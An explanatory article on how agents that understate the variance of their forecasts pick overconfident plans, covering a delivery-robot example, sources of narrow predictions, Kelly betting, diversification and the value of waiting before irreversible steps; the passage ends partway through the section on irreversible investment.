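# How an agent's underestimated variance turns into reckless plans

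## What it means for an agent to underestimate variance

In engineering and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their outcomes, such as a robot, a trading program, an investor or a firm. Many agents predict the probable results of each available action and take the one with the best prospects. Such an agent underestimates variance when its predictions are more exact than its knowledge warrants, so real outcomes differ from the forecast by more, and more often, than the agent expects. This error often makes the agent reckless, but in some settings it makes the agent timid, and in others it makes no difference.

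### A robot, two routes and a forecast

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town on a winter morning. The long route is dry and takes 30 minutes. The short route crosses sixteen blocks of icy pavement and takes 24 minutes on average, but the time varies with how well the tyres grip that day. The robot's software has two parts. Its world model predicts the results of each action the robot might take, and its planner searches over actions, or over policies (rules for choosing actions), for the one the world model scores highest. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces this division to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had a separate module trained to predict its future inputs. The survey adds that a world model must be able to predict many steps ahead, using each prediction as the starting point for the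 next. Engineers call this a rollout.

The world model gives each route a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible travel time. The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, which is in minutes. Suppose the robot's distribution for the icy route is a bell curve with a mean of 24 minutes and a standard deviation of 2, but the actual times over many winter mornings have a standard deviation of 8. For the dry route, the model correctly predicts a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1. The figures are invented, but the gap between 2 and 8 comes from a common modelling mistake, worked through below.

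The robot's 90% interval for the icy route runs from 20.7 to 27.3 minutes, but only about 32% of real trips would fall inside it. That share is the interval's coverage. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, show why this is useful with the example of a government that runs 1,000 flood defences, each built to fail with a probability of 1% a year. If the probabilities are calibrated and the defences fail independently, the government can plan for ten failures a year. If the probabilities come from a method that understates extremes, the government should expect more than ten failures, but it can't tell how many more.

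The planner also needs a way to score a distribution. The standard method in decision theory is expected utility, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility) and averages those numbers, weighted by probability. If utility rises linearly with the payoff, the agent cares only about the average payoff. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, the agent is risk-averse and prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100.

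### Overprecision and optimism

The everyday word for this is "overconfidence," but it has several meanings. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that psychologists use the word for three separate errors, and illustrates them with a ten-question quiz. A student who believes she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. The third error, overprecision, is holding beliefs that are too narrow, and it can be detected only by comparing beliefs with a record of outcomes. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the group was too sure.

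Moore and Healy define overestimation and overprecision using a person's probability distribution over their own score. A person overestimates when the mean is above the true score, and is overprecise when the variance is lower than reality warrants, whatever the mean. For the robot, a predicted average of 18 minutes on the ice would be optimistic, and a standard deviation of 2 is overprecise. A robot that is quite certain the ice will take 40 minutes is overprecise but pessimistic, so it will never take the short route.

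In practice, it is hard to tell an error in the mean from an error in the variance. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the mean determines the variance. A model that gives a plan a 99% chance of success when the real figure is 80% is both too optimistic and too sure, and more data on successes and failures cannot separate the two errors. Moore and Healy describe the same problem in psychology, where about 74% of the studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of single answers. Poor coverage is ambiguous in a related way. If the robot had used the correct standard deviation of 8 minutes but centred its forecast 8 minutes too early, its 90% intervals would have contained about 74% of trips, even though the only fault in their width was that it made no allowance for a misplaced centre.

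### Randomness and ignorance

Some of the variance in a forecast is aleatoric: randomness in the environment, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, that more data would not remove. The rest is epistemic, meaning that it reflects what the agent doesn't know, such as this morning's grip. For a quantity *y* and a model with unknown parameters *θ*, the total splits exactly:

Var(*y*) = E[Var(*y* | *θ*)] + Var(E[*y* | *θ*])

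E[Var(*y* | *θ*)] is the aleatoric part, the spread that would remain, on average, if *θ* were known. Var(E[*y* | *θ*]) is the epistemic part, which measures how much the forecast's mean varies across the values of *θ* that the agent considers possible. A forecast can be too narrow because the agent underestimates either part.

The boundary between them is less sharp than it looks in the equation. As *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out, what one model treats as irreducible noise, a richer model may be able to explain. If the robot had a thermometer, for example, it could predict some of its "random" delay. More data also reduces uncertainty only if it is informative about the situation in question, and a year of trips on dry pavement teaches the robot nothing about ice. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden coin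 determines what happens in one region and has no influence in another. If all the training data come from the region where the coin has no influence, the learner stays as uncertain about the other region as about a coin flip, however much data it collects. A single observation in that other region would remove the uncertainty.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful for planning over many steps, because pedestrians differ from block to block while ignorance about the grip is the same on every block. Some researchers would drop the distinction altogether. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and its losses instead.

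### Where narrow predictions come from

Training only estimates a model's parameters, and the simplest way to predict is to treat those estimates as the true values, which statisticians call the plug-in method. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) gives an example using the exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times. If you estimate its one parameter from ten values and compute the level that a new value should exceed 1% of the time, new values exceed it about 2.3% of the time. With *n* values the exact rate is (1 + ln 100 / *n*)^(−*n*), which falls to about 1.1% at 100 values. This fits a general result in the review *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) that, under regularity conditions, the error in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

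More flexible models need more data than that. Jewson and colleagues fitted a three-parameter distribution, common in studies of extreme weather, to 50 simulated annual values, and the estimated "200-year" levels were exceeded more than once in 100 simulated years. Most of the error is in the tails, where it is easy to overlook. In an example from *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (2021), ignoring parameter uncertainty made the prediction intervals only about 7% narrower but cut the stated chance of crossing a critical level from 5.9% to 4.3%. For an agent that plans around rare disasters, the change in that probability matters much more than the narrower intervals.

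A popular remedy is to train an ensemble of models on the same task and use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Each member's error is the sum of *b*, a mistake that all members share, and *e*, the member's own mistake, but disagreement measures only the spread of *e*. If *b* is large and *e* is small, the members agree closely on a wrong answer, and adding members does not help.

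*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows an ensemble of neural networks underestimating epistemic uncertainty on a one-dimensional curve. The curve oscillates rapidly on its left side, where the data contain almost no noise, but the networks smoothed over the oscillations. Their predictions were similar, so the epistemic estimate stayed low, and their errors were counted as noise, so the aleatoric estimate was too high. Ensembles trained on one dataset from different random starting points also cannot measure how their predictions would have changed with a different dataset. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

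Young's experiments show an extreme case. In a noisy version of the hidden-coin problem, disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training (a nat is a unit of information, and a fair coin flip is worth 0.693), while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The networks had all converged on the same hedged prediction. That prediction was calibrated, so its total uncertainty was correct, but there was no longer any sign that the uncertainty was ignorance, which one look in the right place would remove.

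Predictions can also be too narrow because the model leaves out causes of variation. The robot's model may have no term for a burst water main or a snowplough blocking the pavement. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes a general theory that overprecision results from neglecting the many ways one could be wrong. More data fixes the narrowness that comes from plug-in estimates, but it can make this kind worse. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) shows that a flawed model's uncertainty bands shrink as data accumulate, even though its predictions do not match the data.

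There is no dependable way to allow for a model's structural flaws. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) tested several methods on synthetic data for the electrical behaviour of cells. The methods represented uncertainty better, but all of them still gave too narrow a range in some parts of the tests, and in some cases ignoring the flaws gave the best predictions.

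### Persistent errors and fresh noise

The last source is specific to agents that plan over many steps. An agent may assume that its prediction errors are independent when the same error persists, which can make a good one-step model badly overprecise over a long plan. Suppose the error at each step has standard deviation *s*. Independent errors partly cancel, and because their variances add, the total error after 100 steps has variance 100*s*² and standard deviation 10*s*. If instead a single error persists because the model has one fact wrong that affects every step, nothing cancels. The total is 100 times that error, with a standard deviation of 100*s*. A planner that assumes independence in this case understates the standard deviation by a factor of 10 at 100 steps and √*n* at *n* steps, so the understatement grows with the length of the plan.

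The robot made this mistake when it treated the sixteen blocks on its route as independent. Its time for an icy block is uncertain by half a minute, so independence would give a total uncertainty of √16 × 0.5 = 2 minutes. But grip is the same all along the route on a given morning, so the errors add up to 16 × 0.5 = 8 minutes. Errors that persist only partly can still do harm. If any two steps' errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total is *ns*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), and at 100 steps a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 10*s* to 33*s*.

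Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, found that much of the work on planning with Gaussian processes, a method that learns a probability distribution over whole functions, assumes that model errors are independent from step to step. Their simplest example is a system that keeps 95% of its state at each step and adds an unknown offset and ordinary noise. They simulated 20,000 trajectories with the offset drawn once and held, then again with it redrawn at each step, and the spread was much smaller when it was redrawn. By calculation, an offset with standard deviation *σ* contributes 20*σ* to the long-run spread if it persists and about 3.2*σ* if it is redrawn, so the understatement of its contribution levels off at a factor of about six in this damped system.

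Assuming independence can also overstate the spread. If the coefficient is −0.95, the state swings from side to side and a persistent offset largely cancels itself, contributing about 0.5*σ*, compared with the same 3.2*σ* under independence. But errors that push the same way at every step are the more natural case for travel times, costs and drift.

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, likewise conclude that earlier work on such models wrongly assumed successive states to be independent. The repair is to draw one complete model from the range of plausible ones, keep it for an entire imagined trip, then draw another for the next trip. *SJEPA* (2026) describes this procedure for a learned world model, with ordinary noise still drawn afresh at every step, and warns that good calibration one step ahead does not guarantee good calibration over a long horizon.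 The procedure requires more computation, which in Hewing and colleagues' exact version grows with the cube of the number of steps.

The ensemble's failure does further harm in a rollout. When the networks count a shared mistake as noise, as in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, the one-step forecast may be wide enough. But the rollout redraws that noise at each step, so it cancels out and the multi-step forecast ends up far too narrow.

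### The puzzle of the average

For a large class of agents, underestimating variance does not by itself lead to bad plans. The standard objective for planning inside a world model, as Zidan and colleagues write it, is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. This is an average, so it doesn't depend on how widely outcomes are spread. If each minute on the road costs the robot ten cents, the icy route costs $2.40 on average and the dry one $3.00. The planner picks the icy route whether the standard deviation is 2 minutes, 8 minutes or zero. Correcting the world model's variance estimate would not change the plan, because the planner doesn't use it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks, accordingly counts a wrong uncertainty estimate and an accurate warning that the planner ignores as different failures.

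The argument assumes that the mean stays the same when the spread changes, which isn't guaranteed. Travel time is distance divided by speed, so a robot unsure of its speed should expect a longer trip on average than one certain of the same average speed. Even when the mean doesn't change, variance can affect the decision in several ways.

Curved utility is the textbook case. If the robot's losses grow exponentially with delay, at a rate of 0.25 per minute, and travel times follow a bell curve, then a route is as bad as a trip of fixed length equal to the mean plus 0.125 times the variance. That length is 24.5 minutes for the ice under the robot's model, 32 under the true variance, and about 30.1 for the dry route, so the robot takes the ice when it should take the dry route. Compounding returns give an investor who reinvests all winnings a curve of this general kind.

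Thresholds have the same effect even when the agent's utility function isn't curved. If the parcel must arrive within 32 minutes, the robot forecasts about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being late on the ice and a 2.3% chance on the dry route, but the real risk on the ice is 16%.

Even an agent that cares only about average travel time can benefit from waiting or learning more before it commits. Suppose the robot could test the ice before setting out and switch to the dry route whenever the ice would take more than 30 minutes. Given the real spread, a test that took no time would save a little over one minute per trip on average. The robot, using its own smaller spread, would estimate the saving at about a twentieth of a second, so it would refuse to spend even ten seconds on the test.

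The agent's own actions can also have uncertain effects. If a robot doesn't know how strongly its brakes will slow it on ice, braking harder widens the range of places where it might stop, and a planner that ignores this uncertainty will brake too hard. A planner that compares many plans also tends to select ones whose scores are overestimated, which worsens results even for an agent that maximises only the average outcome.

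Underestimating variance can make an agent too reckless or too cautious, depending on the payoff. Suppose the deadline is changed to 20 minutes, and the robot can decline the order and still receive a tenth of the fee. The dry route has no chance of meeting the deadline. The robot forecasts a 2.3% chance of arriving on time over the ice, so it declines. The real chance is 31%, so crossing the ice would have had a higher expected payoff.

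## Decision theory: stakes too large and too concentrated

The delivery robot could only choose between two routes, but many agents also choose a quantity, such as how much money to invest. For a risk-averse agent, the best quantity is inversely proportional to the variance of the return. An agent that estimates the variance at half its true value therefore stakes twice as much as it should, which in the standard model of compounding wealth eliminates all the growth it expected.

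### How much to stake

Suppose an agent can invest any multiple *f* of its wealth in a risky venture, with the rest in cash at a safe interest rate. If *f* is above 1, the agent borrows the difference. Let *m* be the venture's mean excess return (its average return minus the safe rate) and *v* the variance of that return. In the mean-variance theory that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, the agent scores a stake by

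*mf* − (*γ*/2)*vf*²

where *γ* is its risk aversion. The benefit grows in proportion to the stake and the penalty grows with its square. The score peaks where its slope, *m* − *γvf*, is zero, so the best stake is *m*/(*γv*).

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, approached the problem differently in 1956. He asked which stake makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. Gains and losses multiply, so an investor who gains 50% and then loses 50% has only 75% of the original sum, even though the average return was zero. If *x* is the excess return in one period, wealth relative to cash is multiplied by 1 + *fx*, and the long-run growth rate is the average of ln(1 + *fx*). For small *x* this logarithm is close to *fx* − *f*²*x*²/2. Averaging over many short periods gives a growth rate, above the safe rate, of

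*g*(*f*) = *mf* − *vf*²/2

Growth peaks at the Kelly stake, *f*\* = *m*/*v*, where it equals *m*²/(2*v*). Thorp (2006) derives this in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* as the limit of ever smaller and more frequent bets, with the investor continually adjusting the stake.

The Kelly stake is the mean-variance stake with *γ* = 1, and an agent with *γ* = 2 stakes half as much. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) recounts the economist Robert Merton's theorem that every investor with a power utility function (a standard family that includes the logarithm) holds some fixed multiple of the Kelly stake. All of these stakes have the variance in the denominator.

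### The cost of overbetting

Suppose the agent understates the variance by a factor *k*, so it plans with *v*/*k* and stakes *km*/*v*. Its real growth rate still depends on the true variance:

*g* = *m*(*km*/*v*) − (*v*/2)(*km*/*v*)² = (2*k* − *k*²) × *m*²/(2*v*)

The agent's wealth grows at 2*k* − *k*² times the best possible rate, which is three quarters of that rate at *k* = 1.5 and zero at *k* = 2. Beyond that, its wealth shrinks. The agent's forecast rises as its actual growth falls, because it computes *m*²/(2*v*) with a variance that is too small and so expects *k* times the best growth rate.

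If a fund returns 5% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%, its variance is 0.04. The stake that maximizes long-run growth is then 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 times wealth, which gives growth of 3.1% a year above cash. An investor who believes the standard deviation is 14.1% underestimates the variance by half, stakes 2.5 times wealth and gets no growth above cash. An investor who believes it is 10% stakes five times wealth, expects growth of 12.5% a year above cash and gets −25%. After ten years, this investor typically has about 8% of what cash would have provided.

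If many investors staked five times their wealth on separate funds like this one, however, their average wealth would grow 25% a year faster than cash, because a few would become enormously rich. An agent that cares only about average wealth therefore wants the largest stake it can get, whatever the variance.

A more cautious agent can understate the variance by more before its wealth shrinks. With *γ* = 3, an agent stakes a third of the Kelly amount, so its growth reaches zero only when it understates the variance sixfold. But measured by its own objective, *mf* − (*γ*/2)*vf*², it loses the same proportion of the investment's value as the Kelly investor does. Its mistaken stake gives the same factor, 2*k* − *k*², so at *k* = 2 the investment is worth no more to it than cash.

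Underestimating variance does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. Doubling the variance estimate halves the stake and loses a quarter of the growth, while halving the estimate doubles the stake and loses all of it. The difference is even larger for the risk of a large loss. By Thorp's formula, an investor who bets *c* times Kelly, with *c* below 2, has probability *x*^(2/*c* − 1) of ever falling to a fraction *x* of the starting wealth. Half Kelly and one and a half times Kelly both give three quarters of the maximum growth, but the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth is 12.5% at half Kelly and 79% at one and a half times Kelly.

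The stake is inversely proportional to the variance, so even an unbiased variance estimate leads to overbetting on average. If returns are normally distributed and an investor who knows the mean estimates the variance from *n* returns, the average stake is (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) times the correct one, which is 29% too large with ten returns and about 4% too large with sixty. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite a related proof by Han, Yu and Mathew that plugging estimates into the Kelly formula overstates the true Kelly weights when the logarithms of returns are jointly normal.

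*Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (Ziemba and MacLean, 2011) reports simulations of the consequences, based on US shares from 1926 to 2001. Shares returned 10.2% a year with a standard deviation of 20.3%, while short-term government debt returned 3.9%, so the Kelly stake was 1.53 times wealth. The simulations covered 3,000 forty-year histories at several multiples of that stake, with holdings adjusted once a year. At 1.05 times Kelly, 2,779 of the histories ended with more than the initial 1,000. At 1.57 times Kelly, only 1,875 did, although average final wealth rose from about 183,000 to 896,000. An investor who made the small error of believing that the standard deviation was 16.2% would stake 1.57 times the Kelly amount.

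Some of the simulated investors ended deep in debt. This can't happen in the formula, which assumes the investor trims the stake continuously as losses mount. But real prices sometimes jump. Thorp points out that the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 23% in one day in October 1987. An investor with five times their wealth in the index would have lost 115% of their wealth before they could sell.

The best stake also depends on features of the distribution other than its variance. Downey (2023), in *Why fractional Kelly?*, considers a $100 share with a 60% chance of rising to $125 and a 40% chance of falling to $75, for which the Kelly stake is 80% of wealth. He then adds a 1% chance that the share becomes worthless, and in his simulations the best stake falls to roughly half of wealth (an exact calculation gives 49%). The extra risk lowers the mean return from 5% to about 4% and raises the standard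 deviation only from 24.5% to 26.5%, so an investor could easily miss it in the data. Someone who overlooked it and staked 80% would get about a fifth of the growth they expected.

### Too few bets

When an agent has several investments to choose from, an error in the variance can change the mix as well as the total. Whether the mix changes depends on whether the agent can borrow. Take two independent assets with mean excess returns of 6% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of 20%, and an agent with a risk aversion of 3. If it can borrow or hold cash, it puts 50% of its wealth in the first and 42% in the second. Understating both variances tenfold multiplies both stakes by ten, which raises the total from 92% of its wealth to 917% but leaves the proportions the same.

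Now suppose the agent has a fixed budget and must spend all of it on the two assets. The best share for the first asset is

½ + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/(2*γv*)

With the true variances, the agent puts 54% of its budget in the first asset. If it understates both variances tenfold, it puts in 92%, and at twelvefold it puts in everything. The narrower its predictions, the less it values diversification, until it commits the whole budget because of a one-point difference in mean return. Moving from the correct mix to the first asset alone raises the mean return from 5.5% to 6% and the standard deviation from 14% to 20%. When the agent's own scoring rule is applied with the true variances, the correct mix is as good as a sure 2.5% a year above cash, while the first asset alone is no better than cash.

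The error is often worse for some options than for others. If the agent believes the second asset's standard deviation is 10% and can borrow, it quadruples its stake in that asset and leaves its stake in the first unchanged. An agent that is overprecise mainly about unfamiliar options will therefore favour them, even when its forecasts of their average returns are right.

Ignoring correlation can ruin an agent even if it has estimated every individual variance correctly. Correlated assets behave like correlated errors across the steps of a plan. With *N* similar assets, the variance of an equal mix is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if they were independent, where *ρ* is the correlation between each pair. An agent that assumes independence stakes too much by the same factor. With four assets and a correlation of one third, the factor is 2. If each asset has a mean return of 5% and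 a standard deviation of 20%, a Kelly investor who assumes independence stakes 1.25 times wealth on each. This is twice the right amount, and it reduces the investor's growth to zero.

In Thorp's gambling example, a player who bets on two independent coins at once, each with a 2% edge, should stake almost 2% of wealth on each. If the coins always land the same way, the right stake is 1% on each, because the two bets amount to one. Thorp cites an estimate that the correlation between two blackjack hands at the same table is about 0.5. A player who treated the hands as independent would stake about 1.5 times the right amount.

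Past data can be a poor guide to correlations between assets. Ziemba and MacLean warn that these correlations approach 1 when markets turn suddenly from normal to bad, a danger that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management faced in 1998. The Kelly rule gives little protection against this, because even with correct inputs it tends to put most of an investor's money into a few assets.

### When underestimating variance makes an agent timid

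Wider outcomes have so far been assumed to be bad for the agent, but they are good when its payoff is convex, meaning that it rises faster on good outcomes than it falls on bad ones. A call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, has such a payoff. Suppose the share's price in a year follows a bell curve centered on $100. An option to buy it then for $100 pays, on average, about 0.4 times the standard deviation. That average is $8 if the standard deviation is $20, but an agent that believes the standard deviation is $10 expects only $4. The agent would turn down the option at $6, even though it would be a good purchase.

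The same agent would sell the option for $6, expecting to make $2 but losing $2 on average. Underestimating variance makes it too cautious when buying options and reckless when selling them.

Limited liability also gives the owners of a company a convex payoff, because they keep any value above the company's debts but don't have to cover a shortfall. Suppose a company owes $100 and can choose between a project that returns a sure $106 and one that returns $100 on average with a standard deviation of $20. The owners get $6 from the safe project and about $8 on average from the risky one. If they think the standard deviation is $10, they expect only $4 from the risky project and choose the safe one. They then take less risk than would serve their own interests, but the lenders are better off, and so are the owners and lenders combined.

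Underestimating variance can also make an investor stake too little. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) models a share whose price is either multiplied or divided by a number *u* in each period, with equal chances, while cash earns 5%. Larger swings raise the share's average return, because doubling a price adds more than halving it takes away. The Kelly stake therefore rises from 20% of wealth at *u* = 1.5 to 46% at *u* = 3.

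Lillo and colleagues also let investors trade put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price. With correct estimates, options added nothing to the best growth rate. When the real swings were larger than estimated, investors who held options did better than those who used the plain Kelly rule. Those who had sold options did better when the swings were smaller, so neither position was safe against both errors.

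### Errors in the mean

Overestimating the mean return by a factor of *k* multiplies the Kelly stake by *k*, just as understating the variance by that factor does, with the same effect on growth. Thorp shows that if the true mean is half the estimate, full Kelly betting produces no growth. In practice, the mean is usually the bigger problem because it is much harder to estimate. With 25 years of monthly returns on the 5% fund, the standard error of the mean is 4 percentage points, or 80% of the mean. For bell-curve returns, the standard error of the variance is only about 8% of the variance.

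When an agent is choosing a mix of investments, the damage from an error of a given percentage can also depend on which quantity is misestimated. Ziemba and MacLean report an earlier study by Chopra and Ziemba in which errors in means typically mattered about ten times as much as errors in variances and about twenty times as much as errors in covariances. For investors with logarithmic utility, the ratio of means to variances to covariances was about 100 to 3 to 1. These investors are less risk-averse than most, so variances have less influence on their choices. The ratios come from particular data and rules, but *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports broad agreement on the ranking.

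A planner that treats estimated means as exact can take extreme positions. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets that each have a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. If the investor estimates the first mean at 9%, following the formula means putting 635% of the portfolio into the first asset and selling 535% of it short in the second (borrowing the asset to sell now and buy back later). The two assets move together so closely that this trade appears to earn the difference in means at little risk. But with ten years of data, the standard error of that difference is 0.9 points, so a gap of one point could easily be chance.

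This is overprecision about the mean, and widening the range of predicted returns does little to correct it. DeMiguel and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that accounts for parameter uncertainty by multiplying all the variances and covariances by 1 + 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of months of data. With 120 months, this increases them by less than 1% and leaves the mix unchanged. Fixing the 635% position requires pulling the estimated means closer together or limiting the weights directly.

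### Staking a fraction of Kelly

The simplest protection is to compute the Kelly stake and bet a fixed fraction of it, often half. This still uses the estimated variance, but it leaves room for error. For the fund with a 5% mean and a true standard deviation of 20%, growth above the safe rate works out as follows:

| Believed standard deviation | Full Kelly growth | Half Kelly growth |
|---|---|---|
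| 28.3% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 16.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 14.1% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 11.5% | −9.4% | 2.3% |
| 10% | −25% | 0% |

With correct estimates, betting half the Kelly stake reduces growth by a quarter, but by Thorp's calculation the chance of doubling the starting wealth before halving it rises from 2 in 3 to 8 in 9. For an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, Hakobyan and Lototsky show that reducing the stake from the Kelly value of 50% of wealth to 20% lowers the growth rate per bet from 0.13 to 0.08 and the variance of growth from about 0.22 to 0.03. The Kelly rule is simple to state, and nearly every model discussed it in *KellyBench* (2026), a betting test for language models, but many then fell back on cruder rules.

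People disagree about why an agent should bet less than full Kelly. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* draws on work by Baker and McHale to argue that uncertainty about the odds is reason enough, since betting too much costs more than betting too little. A commenter objected that a Bayesian with logarithmic utility has already included that uncertainty in the probability, and should bet the full Kelly amount for that probability.

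The objection is correct when the probability is the agent's best estimate. In a yes-or-no bet, expected log growth is linear in the win probability, so only the average of the agent's beliefs about that probability affects the stake. Downey's simulations fit this fairly well. For a bet with a 70% chance of winning, letting the true chance vary with a standard deviation of 20 points lowered the best stake only from 40% to about 36% of wealth.

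A raw estimate from data is a different matter, because the highest estimates tend to be partly luck. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the right fraction of Kelly for a raw estimate as

*s*²/(*s*² + *τ*²)

where *s*² is the variance of true returns across the pool of strategies the agent might consider, and *τ*² is the variance of the estimation error. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. Suppose true mean returns in the pool vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the investor estimates one fund's mean at 5% with a standard error of 4 points. The best estimate is then 2.5%, and full Kelly on 2.5% is the same stake as half Kelly on 5%. An agent that makes both corrections ends up with half the right stake, which is safe but costs a quarter of the growth.

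So an agent with a well-calibrated best estimate needs other reasons to bet less, such as greater risk aversion or a suspicion that it has underestimated variances and correlations. Fractional Kelly also doesn't reduce concentration, because halving the 635% and −535% positions leaves their proportions unchanged.

### Equal weighting

Equal weighting, or 1/*N*, divides the budget evenly among *N* assets and needs no estimates of means, variances or correlations. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared it with 14 portfolio models on seven datasets of monthly returns. According to their 2006 draft, each month they estimated each model's inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. They compared the results by trading volume, by the sure return that a risk-averse investor would accept instead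 of the portfolio's uncertain return, and by the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weighting on any of the three measures.

The plain mean-variance rule did particularly badly. Its monthly Sharpe ratio for S&P 500 sectors was 0.38 when DeMiguel and colleagues chose the weights with hindsight from the full data, but 0.08 when they used only past data. Equal weighting had a ratio of 0.19. For international share indexes, the mean-variance ratio fell from 0.21 to −0.07, compared with 0.13 for equal weighting. The models designed to allow for estimation error did only somewhat better. Among the optimising rules, the best Sharpe ratios came from portfolios that ignored estimated means, minimised estimated variance and barred short selling. In these data, then, it was worth using the estimated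 variances but often better to ignore the estimated means.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the mean-variance rule would need before it could be expected to beat equal weighting. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. By their formulas, with 25 assets and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the true best portfolio and 0.12 for equal weighting, the rule needs about 3,100 months if only the means are unknown, but about 150 if only the variances and covariances are.

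The result depends on equal weighting already being fairly good. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou (2023) prove that its Sharpe ratio approaches the best possible as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. Assuming that equal weighting reaches 85% of the best ratio, they calculate that about 3,200 months of data are required for 25 assets, close to the earlier figure. When there were few assets relative to the amount of data, they could beat equal weighting by combining it with estimated portfolios. With many assets they needed extra information, such as known pricing anomalies or machine-learning forecasts, and they caution that those profits might not last.

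Equal weighting can also sacrifice performance. In the S&P sector data, its Sharpe ratio was less than half that of the portfolio chosen with hindsight. That comparison exaggerates the loss, since the hindsight choice also benefits from luck, but an agent with reliable estimates would give up real gains by weighting equally. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) likewise notes that equal weighting can beat the estimated best portfolio while being far from the true best. The review also cites a proof that an investor who plans for the worst plausible distribution moves towards equal weights as the range of plausible distributions grows without limit. In that sense, equal weighting is an extreme form of pessimism, suited to an agent with almost no trust in its model.

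Equal weighting determines how an agent divides its budget but not how large the budget should be, so an agent that can borrow still needs a variance estimate to decide how much to invest. The division also depends on how the agent lists its options. If nine of ten assets are versions of the same bet, equal weighting puts 90% of the budget on that bet.

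## Decision theory: irreversible steps, safety margins and asking first

An investor who has staked too much can sell part of the holding the next day, but a company can't unbuild a factory. Before taking a step it can't undo, an agent can wait for information, leave room for error or ask somebody who knows more. These precautions help when things turn out differently from the forecast, so an agent that underestimates variance undervalues them. The delivery robot made this mistake when it refused to spend ten seconds testing the ice.

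### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as if they were certain. They and the economist Claude Henry, who published a similar analysis the same year, showed why this matters for permanent decisions. Suppose the owner of a wild tract of land can develop it now or leave it alone for a while, and will learn in the meantime how valuable each use is. Developing now is permanent, so the owner gives up the chance to pick the better use later.

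Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of that freedom as

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where *D* and *P* are the later benefits of developed and preserved land. In the first term the owner learns the benefits and then chooses. In the second the owner chooses on the averages alone. The difference can't be negative, and it is zero if the owner is already sure which use is better, so an agent whose forecasts have no variance sees no point in waiting. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself among them, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, which has the same effect.

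Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100, so building today gains $300 on average. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gains $386 on average in today's money. Waiting is $86 better, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales.

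Suppose the firm is overprecise and expects the price to move by only $25 either way. Its average forecast is still correct. Even at $75 a widget the factory would be worth $825, so the firm expects to build next year whichever way the price moves, and a delay would only cost it money. It values waiting at $273 and builds at once. By the same arithmetic, any firm that expects a move of less than about $33 will also build at once.

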